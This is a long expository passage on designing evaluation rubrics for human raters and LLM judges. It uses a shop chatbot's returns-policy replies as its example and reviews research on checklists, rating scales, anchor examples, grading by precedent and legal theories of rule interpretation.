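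The shop might replace "short" with "at most 50 words", but raters would still have to agree on what counts as a word. Most people would count ten words in the reply "Only if they're faulty – bring them in-store and we'll check." A program that splits text at spaces counts eleven, because the dash stands alone, and one that splits at every punctuation mark counts thirteen, because "they're", "in-store" and "we'll" each become two. Over a longer reply, such differences can decide whether it passes. The criterion needs a counting rule, such as "Count each stretch of text between spaces, ignoring any without a letter or digit, and include the greeting and sign-off." Under this rule, the example has ten words.

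### Leaving exact checks to a program

Once the counting rule exists, a program can apply it identically every time, while judge models are unreliable even about length in general. Rao and Callison-Burch had a judge model classify each reply in 100 invented chatbot conversations as too brief, too verbose or about right. It recognized 70% of the replies labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too verbose. A word limit is a cruder idea than verbosity, since a reply can be long because the question requires it, but if the shop really wants a limit, a program should enforce it.

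Programs are good at checking whether a file opens, a date has the right format or a calculation gives the stated total, but they are poor at checking meaning. A program that searched a reply for "faulty" would wrongly reject "only if they're defective" and accept "yes, even if they aren't faulty".

Most criteria for written answers depend on meaning, which limits how much of the rating a program can do. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to turn criteria from rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies into code checks. They had a language model try to match each of 75 criteria to one of four simple checkers, which looked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting debris and words shared with the source. It found no matches. Four narrow checkers are a weak test of what code can do, but the result suggests that general rubrics contain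 few requirements a program could check. Writers who want to use code usually have to add requirements it can check, as the shop did with its word limit.

After these repairs, the shop's sentence has become four criteria:

1. The reply states that the customer can return opened headphones only if they are faulty. Any wording with this meaning passes.
2. The policy supports every condition the reply sets for a return and every promise it makes about one.
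3. The reply includes at least one step the customer can take next, such as contacting the shop.
4. The reply has at most 50 words, counted by a program under the rule above.

Raters disagreed about whether the curt reply "Only if they are faulty" was helpful. It now passes the first, second and fourth criteria and fails the third, and raters with different ideas of good service should still agree on those results.

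### Evidence on checklists

A list of yes-or-no criteria like the shop's is a checklist, and researchers have tested checklists mainly with judge models. The early benchmark InFoBench breaks each instruction to a model into pass-or-fail requirements and reports the share the model met, as Malaquias explains. CheckEval extends the idea to broad qualities such as coherence. People first divide each quality into narrower ones and write a question for each. A language model then adds variations, and a filter removes redundant or off-topic questions. The judge answers yes or no to every question, and the score is the share of yes answers.

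Lee and colleagues compared this with G-Eval, a method that asks the judge for a score on each quality. Across 12 judge models, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on news summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 on dialogues. Large models gained most, reaching 0.67 on the summaries, compared with 0.24 for small models. For most judges, the checklist scores also correlated better with human ratings, but the size of the improvement varied. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50 for GPT-4o and from 0.52 to 0.55 for Mistral-Large.

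Some of the rise in alpha may come from the answer format, because two judges can differ by one point on a five-point scale but have only two options on a checklist. Lee and colleagues report that format alone does not account for the gain. They also had three people apply the relevance questions to 100 summaries, with each person giving about 10,000 answers. The kappa among the three was 0.53, so they still disagreed fairly often about questions written to be simple.

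The questions need checking. When Lee and colleagues let language models choose the narrower qualities, the models confused coherence with fluency, so people chose them instead. Human checkers also wanted to delete one or two more questions per quality, mostly because those questions overlapped with others. Deleting them barely changed the correlation with human ratings. With about 25 questions per quality, a duplicate has little influence, but in a rubric of four criteria it would count for a quarter of the score.

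*Ask, Don't Judge* reports similar benefits for BinEval, another method based on yes-or-no questions, which matched or beat G-Eval and other strong methods on three collections of summaries and dialogues. Other studies found much smaller benefits. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of generating checklists with eight judge models, and used a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts varied. This selective use brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations when the judges chose the better of two replies, but in none when they scored replies from 1 to 5. No way of generating checklists was best in every case.

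Furuhashi and colleagues also noticed that many checklist items with little relation to the human scores closely resembled items that people had written. The checklists may have included items that didn't matter, or the people who gave overall scores may not have followed their own stated criteria. Because a low correlation with overall human scores is consistent with both explanations, it is weak grounds for discarding an item.

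In *SESSE* (2026), a judge answered sub-questions built from its own past mistakes. The method needed about 282 model calls per example, but its accuracy in choosing the better of two replies did not differ significantly from that of one overall judgment. Compared with the overall judgment, it did worst on code and reasoning, where an answer can have many good parts and still not work. Han and Kim found that merely presenting a rubric as a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement between five judges, from 0.577 to 0.556 on summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on medical conversations. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for criterion-by-criterion rubrics over overall ones.

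The studies may conflict partly because they split different things. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judge models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as only partially supported. Under one group of instructions, the judge gave an overall verdict. Under another, it split the candidate into claims and checked each one, and under a third, it split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the candidate.

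On a set of questions with several correct answers, where half the candidates omitted half of the reference, three judges were right 70–85% of the time with the overall rubric. Splitting the candidate lowered this to 55–78%, and splitting the reference raised it to 87–98%. The shop's case shows why. A rater who checks every claim in "You can return items within 30 days" will find each one in the policy and may never notice that the rule about opened audio items is missing, while a rater who looks for that rule will notice at once.

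Splitting the candidate answer did at least as well as the overall rubric on a different set, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference. It also did better on 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand under a looser standard for omissions. So neither way of splitting is better in general. Checking for required facts, as the shop's first criterion does, catches omissions, while checking the reply's claims, as the second does, catches unsupported additions.

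*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting language models, supports the use of required facts. A judge that gave each answer a single score had a correlation of only 0.35 with experts. *Thomson* reports that criteria drawn from the reference answer to each question closed most of the gap to human experts. The shop's first criterion has the same form. A general checklist for whether each reply is clear, relevant and complete leaves the rater to supply the facts, and the studies give less reason to expect it to work well.

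### Pass or fail, or a scale?

Yes-or-no criteria work badly when an answer is good in some places and poor in others. Lee and colleagues give the example of a long text that is coherent in its first half and confused in its second. A scale can record partial success, but it adds boundaries between levels, and raters can disagree at each one.

The usual labels give them little help. "Somewhat helpful", "helpful" and "very helpful" differ only in degree, just as the Thai regulation's "acceptable" and "somewhat acceptable" do. If the shop wanted a scale for the next step, it could describe a visible difference at each boundary:

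- 0: The reply includes no next step.
- 1: The reply includes a next step but no details of how to take it.
- 2: The reply includes a next step and explains how to take it, for example by giving the shop's phone number.

A rater can decide between 1 and 2 by looking for the details. A fourth level would need another difference that raters can see, and if the writer can't describe one, the scale should have only three levels.

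Many rubrics ignore this and give every criterion the same number of levels, because a neat grid is easy to write. Humphry and Heldsinger studied one such grid, which about 200 raters used to mark some 87,000 pupils' stories a year. Seven of its nine criteria had scores from 0 to 7. The totals bunched around 9, 18 and 27, which are the totals for a pupil who gets 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion, so the rubric was in effect sorting pupils into three groups. About 55% of pupils had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria.

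Humphry and Heldsinger tested whether the bunching came from a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a story shapes its score on every criterion. They had each rater mark only one criterion, without seeing anyone else's scores, but the bunching persisted. Next they rewrote the descriptions that overlapped, such as those about complications and connected ideas, which reduced it only modestly. Finally, a team compared about 100 stories and gave each criterion as many levels as they could distinguish, including seven for vocabulary and three for paragraphing. The bunching, which had appeared in five successive years, disappeared and did not return for the next three.

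The new rubric also replaced some of the criteria, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the number of levels. But the experiment shows that a high reliability figure can be misleading. The old rubric had a slightly higher index of internal reliability (0.96, compared with 0.94), because criteria look consistent when a pupil gets the same score on all of them. In a separate study, scores from the new rubric correlated at 0.92 with a ranking that judges produced by comparing stories in pairs, which suggests that the scores did measure writing quality.

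### Numbers on a scale

Judge models' scores also depend on the numbers attached to the levels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbering of scales without changing the descriptions, so that 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent". They converted the reversed scores back before comparing them with the originals. To allow for ordinary inconsistency, they also had each judge grade everything again with the original numbering.

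Gemma-4-31B repeated its own scores for summaries 97.7% of the time when the numbering stayed the same, but only 80.8% after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Reversing the numbering lowered agreement more than repetition did in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. In 25 combinations, the drop was larger than the researchers' two-point tolerance and statistically distinguishable from zero.

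The results show that the judges were not going by the descriptions alone, and that a rubric should never mix scales on which high is good with scales on which high is bad. They don't show that judges misuse ordinary scales, because most people, and most of the text that models learn from, would lead a judge to expect 1 to be the worst score, not the best. Kim and colleagues suggest grading once with high scores as best and once with low scores as best, then averaging the two. This made the scores less dependent on the numbering without weakening their match with human ratings, but it requires a second pass. Another option is to have the judge choose a description and let a program assign the points. Rao and Callison-Burch's software does this and shuffles the order of the options, although Kim and colleagues did not test whether it removes the effect.

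### "Cannot tell" and numerical tolerances

Raters sometimes lack the information they need to reach a verdict. If the assistant replies, "See the attached returns form," and the rater can't open the form, they have to guess if the only options are pass and fail. Rao and Callison-Burch give judges a "cannot assess" option but restrict it to cases such as missing attachments or garbled text, so that judges don't use it to avoid hard decisions. A reply with no next step should fail the third criterion rather than be marked "cannot assess." Their rubric for chatbots also has a separate "not applicable" option, which would suit a criterion about specific recommendations when the user has asked for a definition.

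The writer must decide in advance how such verdicts affect the score, because otherwise two raters who agree on every verdict could report different scores. Suppose a reply passes three of the shop's four criteria and the rater can't assess the fourth. If all four count equally, the reply scores 100% if the fourth is left out, 75% if it counts as a fail, and 87.5% if it gets half credit.

Numerical answers need a tolerance for similar reasons. SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, prints an acceptable range beside numerical answers where an exact match would be too strict. An explicit range such as "from 1,140 to 1,260 inclusive" is better than "within 5% of 1,200", which raters may miscalculate, or "about 1,200", which they may interpret differently. The right width depends on what the number is for. An estimate of a city's population can be a few per cent out and still be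 useful, but a shop that gives customers 30 days may not want to pass a reply that gives them "a month", since some months have 31.

### Explicit criteria that still divide experts

Experts can disagree widely on a criterion even when it has definitions, a counting rule and a pass mark. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists nine symptoms of major depression. A diagnosis requires at least five during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. In field trials before the manual came out in 2013, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, and their kappa for major depression was only 0.28.

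Some of the manual's wording still calls for judgment, such as the requirement that loss of interest be "markedly" greater than usual. Better wording might reduce the disagreement this causes, but it can't stop a patient from describing the same two weeks differently to two clinicians. The pass mark of five symptoms adds another difficulty, because two clinicians can agree on eight of the nine symptoms and still reach opposite diagnoses if one counts five and the other four.

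## Examples of passes, failures and borderline cases

Defining "markedly" in the DSM-5 would require other words of degree, such as "clearly" or "considerably", and clinicians would disagree about those too. If the manual instead gave an example of a patient whose loss of interest is only just great enough to count, clinicians could compare their own patients with that one. They might still disagree about patients who closely resemble the example, but they would probably disagree about fewer patients overall.

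The shop's third criterion needs an example for the same reason. It asks for "at least one step the customer can take next, such as contacting the shop." Many customer-service replies end with a polite line like "Contact us if you have any other questions." One rater passes such a reply because it invites the customer to contact the shop. Another fails it because the invitation has nothing to do with the return. The shop can settle this by adding two graded replies to the criterion:

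- Pass: "Only if they are faulty. If yours are, contact us."
- Fail: "Only if they are faulty. For anything else, contact us."

These two replies are a boundary pair, meaning they are nearly identical but one just passes and the other just fails. Only a few words differ, so those words must explain the different verdicts. The pair shows that not every invitation to contact the shop counts as a next step. It also shows that a next step doesn't need a phone number or an address, because the first reply passes without either. It doesn't show whether "See our website" would be enough, which would take another pair.

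### Kinds of example

Boundary pairs suit a rubric with a single dividing line. For a scale, raters also need anchor examples, graded sample answers that show what each level means. One set of marking instructions reproduced by Huynh and colleagues requires anchor essays to be typical and "solid, rather than controversial or borderline". Each score has two or three anchors, and the middle scores have one each from the upper, middle and lower part of their range. A rater who studies them learns what a typical 3 looks like, but learns less about where a 3 becomes a 4. A rubric for a scale therefore needs boundary pairs too, and answers on which raters have already disagreed are a good source of them.

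A counter-example is an answer that seems to fall under a criterion but does not. Alansari and Luqman (2025) used counter-examples in *AraHalluEval*, where native speakers checked the Arabic output of 12 language models for hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported content. One type of hallucination was a grammatical error, and annotators could easily have flagged every slip. The counter-examples helped show them that only errors that cause a misunderstanding count. After a pilot, the researchers added more counter-examples for borderline cases, but they did not measure how much these improved agreement. The failing reply in the shop's pair is also a counter-example, because it contains the words "contact us" and still fails.

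Examples are more useful with a written reason, because raters may otherwise draw the wrong lesson from them. A rater who saw only the shop's pair could conclude that a reply must mention the customer's own headphones. The shop could prevent this by adding, "The first reply passes because contacting the shop would help with this return. The second sends the customer to the shop about something else."

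### Anchor papers and staff appraisal

In 1961, Diederich and colleagues asked 53 people from different professions to grade 300 texts without criteria or examples. Every text received at least five different grades. The average correlation between raters ranged from 0.22 for business executives to 0.41 for English teachers, according to Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh's account of the study in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?* (2023). To reduce such variation, examination boards now commonly give markers anchor papers, which are real essays with agreed scores.

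Bouwer and colleagues tested how much such examples help. They had 36 untrained university students grade persuasive letters by primary-school pupils. One group gave an overall mark out of ten, and another filled in a checklist of 15 yes-or-no items. A third compared each letter with five sample letters, spaced evenly from weak to strong, each with an explanation of its place on the scale. In the group that gave overall marks, 35% of the variation in scores came from some raters being stricter than others. This figure was 8% with the sample letters and also 8% with the checklist, which contained no sample letters.

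The sample letters did not clearly help raters rank the pupils' letters in the same order. For one writing task, the reliability of a single rater's scores was 0.64 with sample letters and 0.48 with overall marks. For the other, the figures were 0.48 and 0.60, and neither difference was statistically significant. With only four to seven raters per group on each task, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But after differences in raters' strictness were excluded, disagreement about particular letters and random error made up 38–40% of the remaining variation under all three methods. The main benefit of the sample letters was therefore that raters used the same part of the scale. This matters wherever there is a pass mark, because raters who rank letters in the same order can still disagree about which ones pass.

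Changing the examples can change the scores even when the rubric stays the same. In *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009), one group of raters had anchor papers from the pupils' own school grade, while another had anchor papers from three grades. Both groups scored the same writing samples with the same rubric, but their scores differed in level and rank order. Raters using the same rubric should therefore also use the same examples.

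Employers have a similar problem when a manager must rate an employee's "initiative" from 1 to 5 without a description of what a 3 means. In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed behaviourally anchored rating scales, which attach examples of behaviour to points on the scale. A 3 for initiative might be "reports an empty shelf but waits to be told to fill it".

Reviews of staff appraisal, including Landy and Farr (1980), have mostly concluded that a scale's format makes little difference to the reliability of ratings. Results for job interviews are better. Taylor and Small (2002) pooled 19 sets of interview results and found that reliability between interviewers averaged 0.77 with anchored scales and 0.73 without. The scores' correlation with later job performance differed more, at 0.35 with anchored scales and 0.26 without. *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally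 Anchored Rating Scales for Evaluating Structured Interview Performance* (Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues, 2017) also associates anchored scales with greater reliability and less bias. One possible reason interviews benefit more is that interviewers on a panel hear the same answers, whereas two managers may have seen an employee on different days, and examples on a scale can't make up for evidence a rater lacks.

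Anchored scales may make up for missing expertise. Maurer found in 2002 that people who knew a job well rated interviews no better than novices did when both groups used them.

### Examples for judge models

Huynh and colleagues tested examples on two judge models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. They used school essays that people had already scored for separate traits, such as ideas and word choice. One set argued for an opinion, and the other two responded to a text the pupils had read. The researchers kept the human scores and changed only the models' instructions.

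The original trait rubrics had no examples. The edited versions added three sample essays (one high, one medium and one low) and background on how pupils wrote the essays and how markers should treat them. Because both changes came together, the results don't show how much of the effect came from the examples alone.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how often the model and the humans put a pair of essays in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. Tau is 1 if the orders always match and 0 if they are unrelated. It does not measure strictness, the area where sample letters most helped Bouwer and colleagues' raters. The table gives tau for the argumentative essays, with each trait scored in a separate request.

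| Trait | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, original | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Organization | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Word choice | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Conventions | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

GPT-4o improved significantly on all five traits, while Llama got significantly worse on organization, word choice and sentence fluency. With the edits, GPT-4o only reached about the same level as Llama without them, so the edits may have supplied something that Llama already had and GPT-4o lacked. On the other two sets of essays, GPT-4o improved significantly on all eight traits, by 0.01 to 0.07. Llama improved significantly on two and did not change significantly on the other six.

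The edits also increased agreement between the two models on 12 of the 13 traits. For word choice in the argumentative essays, tau between the models rose from 0.62 to 0.64, while Llama's scores moved away from the human scores. The differences are small, but they show that raters given the same examples can agree more with one another without getting closer to the standard the examples are meant to convey.

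The original rubrics for a single overall score contained 10 to 18 sample essays. When Huynh and colleagues cut these to three, GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on the argumentative essays and from 0.695 to 0.687 on the second set, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. All three changes were statistically significant. Only the sample essays for the first two sets came with explanations of their scores, so the researchers suggest that the explanations may have been more useful than the scores. But the third rubric was also the only one written for a single essay question, which could explain the result equally well.

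The second task was to judge how well language models had followed instructions. Three examples raised tau for an overall score from 0.54 to 0.59 with GPT-4o and from 0.47 to 0.58 with Llama, but neither gain was statistically significant with only 250 responses. When the judges answered yes-or-no questions about each response, the edits barely changed tau, which went from 0.46 to 0.47 with GPT-4o and from 0.45 to 0.43 with Llama. Asking each question in a separate request helped far more. When the models answered all the questions at once, tau was only 0.17 for both.

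The examples probably helped little in the instruction task because each instruction had its own yes-or-no questions. An example could show what a "yes" looks like in general, but not where the boundary lay for the question at hand. In the essay task, every sample essay answered the same question as the essay the model had to score.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested much shorter examples. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for reports by AI research assistants, and the researchers compared versions with and without a brief list of things that would meet each criterion, such as a particular study or policy. They measured how well a judge model's verdicts matched those of human experts with an F1 score from 0 to 100, which penalizes both wrong and missed verdicts. The lists raised the score by 1.2 to 2.8 points for pass-or-fail verdicts, depending on which assistant had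 written the reports, and by 2.5 to 3.6 points when the judge could also answer "partially satisfied".

The researchers then had a language model expand the criteria with qualifiers and more examples, and the score fell by 15 to 22 points. They attribute the fall to changes in meaning and emphasis. For example, a criterion that requires a report to name a policy might become one that requires it to discuss the policy. If the human experts worked from the original wording, part of the fall reflects the judge applying different criteria rather than becoming less consistent. Either way, people should check model-written examples against the original criterion, as Alansari and Luqman did with the examples GPT-4o drafted for their guidelines.

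### How examples mislead raters

Raters can be swayed by a superficial match between an answer and an example. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, 180 people watched and rated recorded lectures. Their scales described good or bad behaviour that occurred in the recordings but was not typical of the lecturer, and their ratings shifted towards those descriptions. The shift was similar whether they read the scale before or after watching, so the examples probably affected what raters remembered rather than what they noticed.

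The phrase "such as contacting the shop" has the same weakness, because a rater who spots "contact us" in a reply may not check the rest. To guard against this, both replies in the boundary pair include "contact us". Writers can apply the same idea to length and tone. If every passing example is long and friendly and every failing one is curt, raters may start to reward length and friendliness.

An example can also contradict another part of the rubric. If the shop had chosen "Only if they are faulty. If yours are, bring them in with your receipt" as its passing reply, the example would meet the third criterion but fail the second, because the policy doesn't mention receipts. A rater who sees it marked "Pass" might conclude that inventing a receipt rule is acceptable. To catch such conflicts, someone other than the writer can grade each example on every criterion without seeing the intended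 verdict.

Examples of common cases may not help with unusual ones. In a second experiment by Bouwer and colleagues, ten raters used sample letters from one persuasive task to grade pupils' letters from other tasks. Their scores were as consistent for persuasive letters on a new topic as for those on the same topic as the samples. For letters of advice to another child, reliability across five raters fell from 0.92 to 0.84 with one set of samples, and by a smaller, statistically non-significant amount with the other. Raters always graded the letters of advice last, so tiredness may have contributed. Even so, examples about opened headphones probably won't help the shop much with questions about repairs.

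The order of the examples can also affect a judge model's verdicts. Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that reordering the same examples substantially changed how accurately language models classified texts (cited in Huynh and colleagues). A writer can test for this by having the judge grade a batch of answers with the examples in several orders. If the verdict on an answer changes with the order, the examples don't make clear how to grade it.

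### Grading by precedent

Writers can't anticipate every borderline case, but they can let the set of examples grow as raters work. In grading by precedent, raters keep a record of past decisions and must follow them in similar cases, much as courts follow earlier rulings. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, turn this into a procedure with three steps:

1. A program retrieves the past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one.
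2. The rater marks each retrieved case as a precedent, if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, or as not applicable.
3. The decisions in the chosen precedents determine the new verdict.

The rater therefore judges only which past cases are similar, and those cases determine the verdict. If two raters reach different verdicts, they can compare the precedents they chose to find where they disagreed.

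Chen and Zhang compared precedents with written rules on two tasks. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments. Two groups of crowd workers, one with experience of being targeted by toxic posts and one without, rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the community's or group's recorded decision. In four of the five groups, people were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate with 15 retrieved precedents than with written rules, and language models were 21 to 33 points more accurate. In the fifth, a community that judges personal disputes, neither people nor models improved significantly.

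The human raters also gave their own verdicts after reading the past cases, which they were free to ignore. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written rules. In the fifth group, again the exception, they were 20 points more accurate. For most groups, then, the gain came from having to follow relevant examples rather than from merely seeing them.

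These gains are partly due to the design of the comparison. The precedents came from the same records as the correct answers, so they contained information about each community's habits that its written rules left out. Accuracy is also different from agreement between raters, although two raters who usually match the same record will usually match each other. In some groups accuracy levelled off after three to five retrieved cases, while in one it was still rising at ten. A very small set of cases may not include a suitable precedent.

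The Thai bar examiners had the same dispute over a missing citation in three essays. If they had agreed on a ruling for the first essay and treated it as a binding precedent, they would probably have scored the other two alike.

That ruling could still have been wrong. Chen and Zhang assume that past decisions are reliable, but raters who follow a wrong one will all repeat the mistake. Precedents also go out of date. If the shop began to accept opened headphones in any condition, it would have to discard every past decision that passed a reply for saying "only if they are faulty".

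## Scope clauses and rules for criteria that conflict

Suppose that on 1 June the shop starts to accept opened headphones, faulty or not. A week later, two raters grade a reply that the assistant sent in May: "Only if they are faulty. If yours are, contact us." The second criterion requires "the policy" to support every condition in the reply. One rater uses the May policy and passes the reply, while the other uses the new policy and fails it. The criterion doesn't specify which version to use, so neither rater has misread it.

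A scope clause is a sentence that fills such a gap by stating what a criterion covers, what it leaves out and what evidence counts. A writer can find most of these gaps by asking six questions, which the table answers for the headphones rubric.

| Question | Clause | A case it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the answer counts? | Grade everything the assistant sends in reply, but not the pages it links to. | "See our returns page" fails the first criterion, even if the page gives the rule about faults. |
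| What evidence may raters use? | Use only the policy text supplied with the reply. | A reply doesn't fail for leaving out a legal right that one rater happens to know about. |
| As of what date? | Use the policy in force when the customer asked. | The reply from May passes. |
| From whose point of view? | Judge the next step as a customer who has seen only this conversation. | "Follow the usual procedure" fails the third criterion, although the shop's staff would know what to do. |
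| Which faults should raters ignore? | Ignore spelling, tone and missing greetings unless they change the meaning. | "Only if their faulty" passes the first criterion. |
| What if the rubric is silent? | A fault that no criterion mentions does not affect the verdict. Report it to the rubric's author. | A reply that also advertises a sale can pass, with a note. |

The clause on evidence requires raters to ignore things they know, because two raters rarely know the same things and a verdict shouldn't depend on whether a rater has studied consumer law. If the shop wants replies to reflect the law, it can give every rater the relevant passage.

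The policy also leaves unclear whether the 30-day limit applies to faulty headphones, so raters can't tell whether it supports the reply "Yes, if they are faulty and you bought them within the last 30 days." The shop could add to the rubric, "If the policy has two reasonable readings, accept a condition or promise that either reading supports." Raters would then agree to pass this reply. But they would also pass a reply that promises to take back faulty headphones at any time, so two customers could get opposite answers that both count as correct. The shop would have to clarify the policy to prevent this.

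### Why a list of exceptions is never complete

The shop can't cover every case by adding more clauses. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in a 1957 lecture at Harvard, using the example of a rule that forbids people to take vehicles into a public park (discussed in Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it's unclear whether it also keeps out bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

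In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) gives two reasons why a list of what the rule allows, such as bicycles and roller skates, can never be complete. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and their own aim is incomplete. When they banned vehicles, they decided that peace in the park mattered more than letting cars in. If they never thought of an electric toy car, they didn't decide whether peace also matters more than children's fun. When a child turns up with one, someone has to make that choice, and asking the rule-makers what they meant won't help, because they had no view about toy cars.

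The shop's staff are in the same position. Suppose a customer writes, "I'm at your returns desk with some opened headphones. Can I return them?" The assistant replies, "Only if they are faulty." The reply fails the third criterion because it has no next step, but the next step would be to go to the returns desk, and the customer is already there. The staff wrote the criterion for customers at home, so they now have to decide whether it should apply at the desk.

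More exact wording doesn't remove the problem and can make the result worse. Hart warns that a rule-maker who fixes a word's meaning rigidly settles future cases "in the dark". The shop's word limit defines a word as a stretch of text between spaces. Thai doesn't put spaces between words, so a very long reply in Thai could count as fewer than 50. Every rater would get the same count, but it wouldn't show how long the reply was.

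Lists of exceptions work for some rules. Hart's example is killing, which almost always matters more than anything else about the situation, so a law can forbid it and name a few exceptions such as self-defence. But what counts as careful driving depends on too many things that vary from one road to the next, so the law requires "reasonable care" and lets courts decide what that means in each case. By the same reasoning, the shop can ban invented promises and list the few harmless exceptions. A general standard with graded examples would be better for judging whether a reply shows enough sympathy to an upset customer, although raters would agree less often about it.

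### What a purpose statement and a default rule add

With a purpose statement, raters know what a criterion is for, which can guide them in cases that nobody listed. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, a reply to Hart, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) argued that people can't apply a rule without some idea of its purpose, even in cases that seem easy. He took Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park and imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller says a noisy car seems an easy case only because every likely purpose of the rule, whether quiet or safety, would be a reason to exclude it.

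He also imagined a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who dozed off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. By the wording, only the passenger broke the law. If the law exists to stop people using the station as a bedroom, the judge should fine the other man.

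The shop's difficult case might be the reply "Only if they are faulty. You will need to hand them over at the desk." One rater fails it on the second criterion because the policy doesn't state this condition, while another passes it because returning something means handing it over. The shop can settle this by adding, "This criterion protects customers from rules and promises that the shop has not made." The reply then passes because handing over the headphones is part of any return, but a reply that demands a receipt still fails.

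A rule's stated purpose has to be specific. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that Hart may have hesitated over whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers bicycles because some parks are for quiet walks and others for active recreation. Saying that the rule exists "for the benefit of visitors" would not settle the question, because cyclists are visitors too.

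Purpose statements can also make raters disagree, because raters who may overrule clear wording whenever it seems to defeat the purpose will do so at different points. Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, sees an apparent strong consensus among legal theorists for Hart's view that a rule's core meaning doesn't depend on its purpose. Schauer treats the deeper question as how formal a legal system should be, which different systems can reasonably answer differently. A rubric should probably be fairly formal. If raters use the purpose only to choose between readings that the wording allows, they will all pass the long Thai reply, and the author can correct the counting rule once someone reports the problem. Until then, raters will give a few silly verdicts, which matters less in a test of a shop assistant than in a criminal court.

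A default rule covers cases that neither the wording nor the purpose settles. Courts have developed opposite defaults, such as treating a matter the text doesn't cover as uncovered, or applying general words as broadly as they can. Raters would agree more with either default than with none, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. The shop chose to let unlisted faults pass. A hospital that tests a medical assistant might prefer that raters withhold a pass and ask.

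Hart points out that rules for interpreting other rules can reduce uncertainty but never eliminate it, because they also contain general words. The shop's clauses, for example, use the phrases "reasonable readings" and "change the meaning", and raters will sometimes disagree about what those mean.

### Telling judge models how to read a rule

He et al. measured how much instructions for interpreting a rule reduce disagreement. They started with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for Claude and picked the five on which their five judge models had disagreed most. The models applied each of these rules to 5,000 conversations, first with no guidance and then with each of 12 instructions based on principles that courts use to interpret laws. One instruction was to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, another was to follow the rule's purpose, and a third was not to extend the rule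 to anything it doesn't cover.

The table gives the average entropy of the five verdicts. Entropy is 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for a three-to-two split.

| What the response must do | No instruction | Keep to the wording | Follow the purpose | Leave uncovered cases out | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
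| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Desire solely humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and instruction, stayed the same in two and rose in three. No instruction was best for every rule. The instruction to treat any list in a rule as complete helped most with the rules about equality and human control, but made no difference to the rule about caution. Even the best instruction left a good deal of disagreement about every rule.

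An average can also hide new disagreements. He and his colleagues therefore calculated how much each instruction reduced entropy where the models had disagreed, and subtracted how much it raised entropy where they had been unanimous. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 instructions scored above zero, the one that told the models to assume that every word in the rule adds something. The two results are compatible because the models had been unanimous in only about one conversation in seven under that rule. New splits in those few conversations barely affect the overall average, but the subtraction gives those conversations as much weight as all the others combined.

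Without an instruction on how to read the rules, all five models tended overall to favor the broad reading in conversations where the narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, though for some rules most of them leaned toward the narrow one. The instruction to leave out cases the rules don't cover was often among those that matched the models' usual verdicts least. A writer who wants raters to ignore faults that the rubric doesn't mention should therefore say so in the rubric, because a judge model may well count them otherwise.

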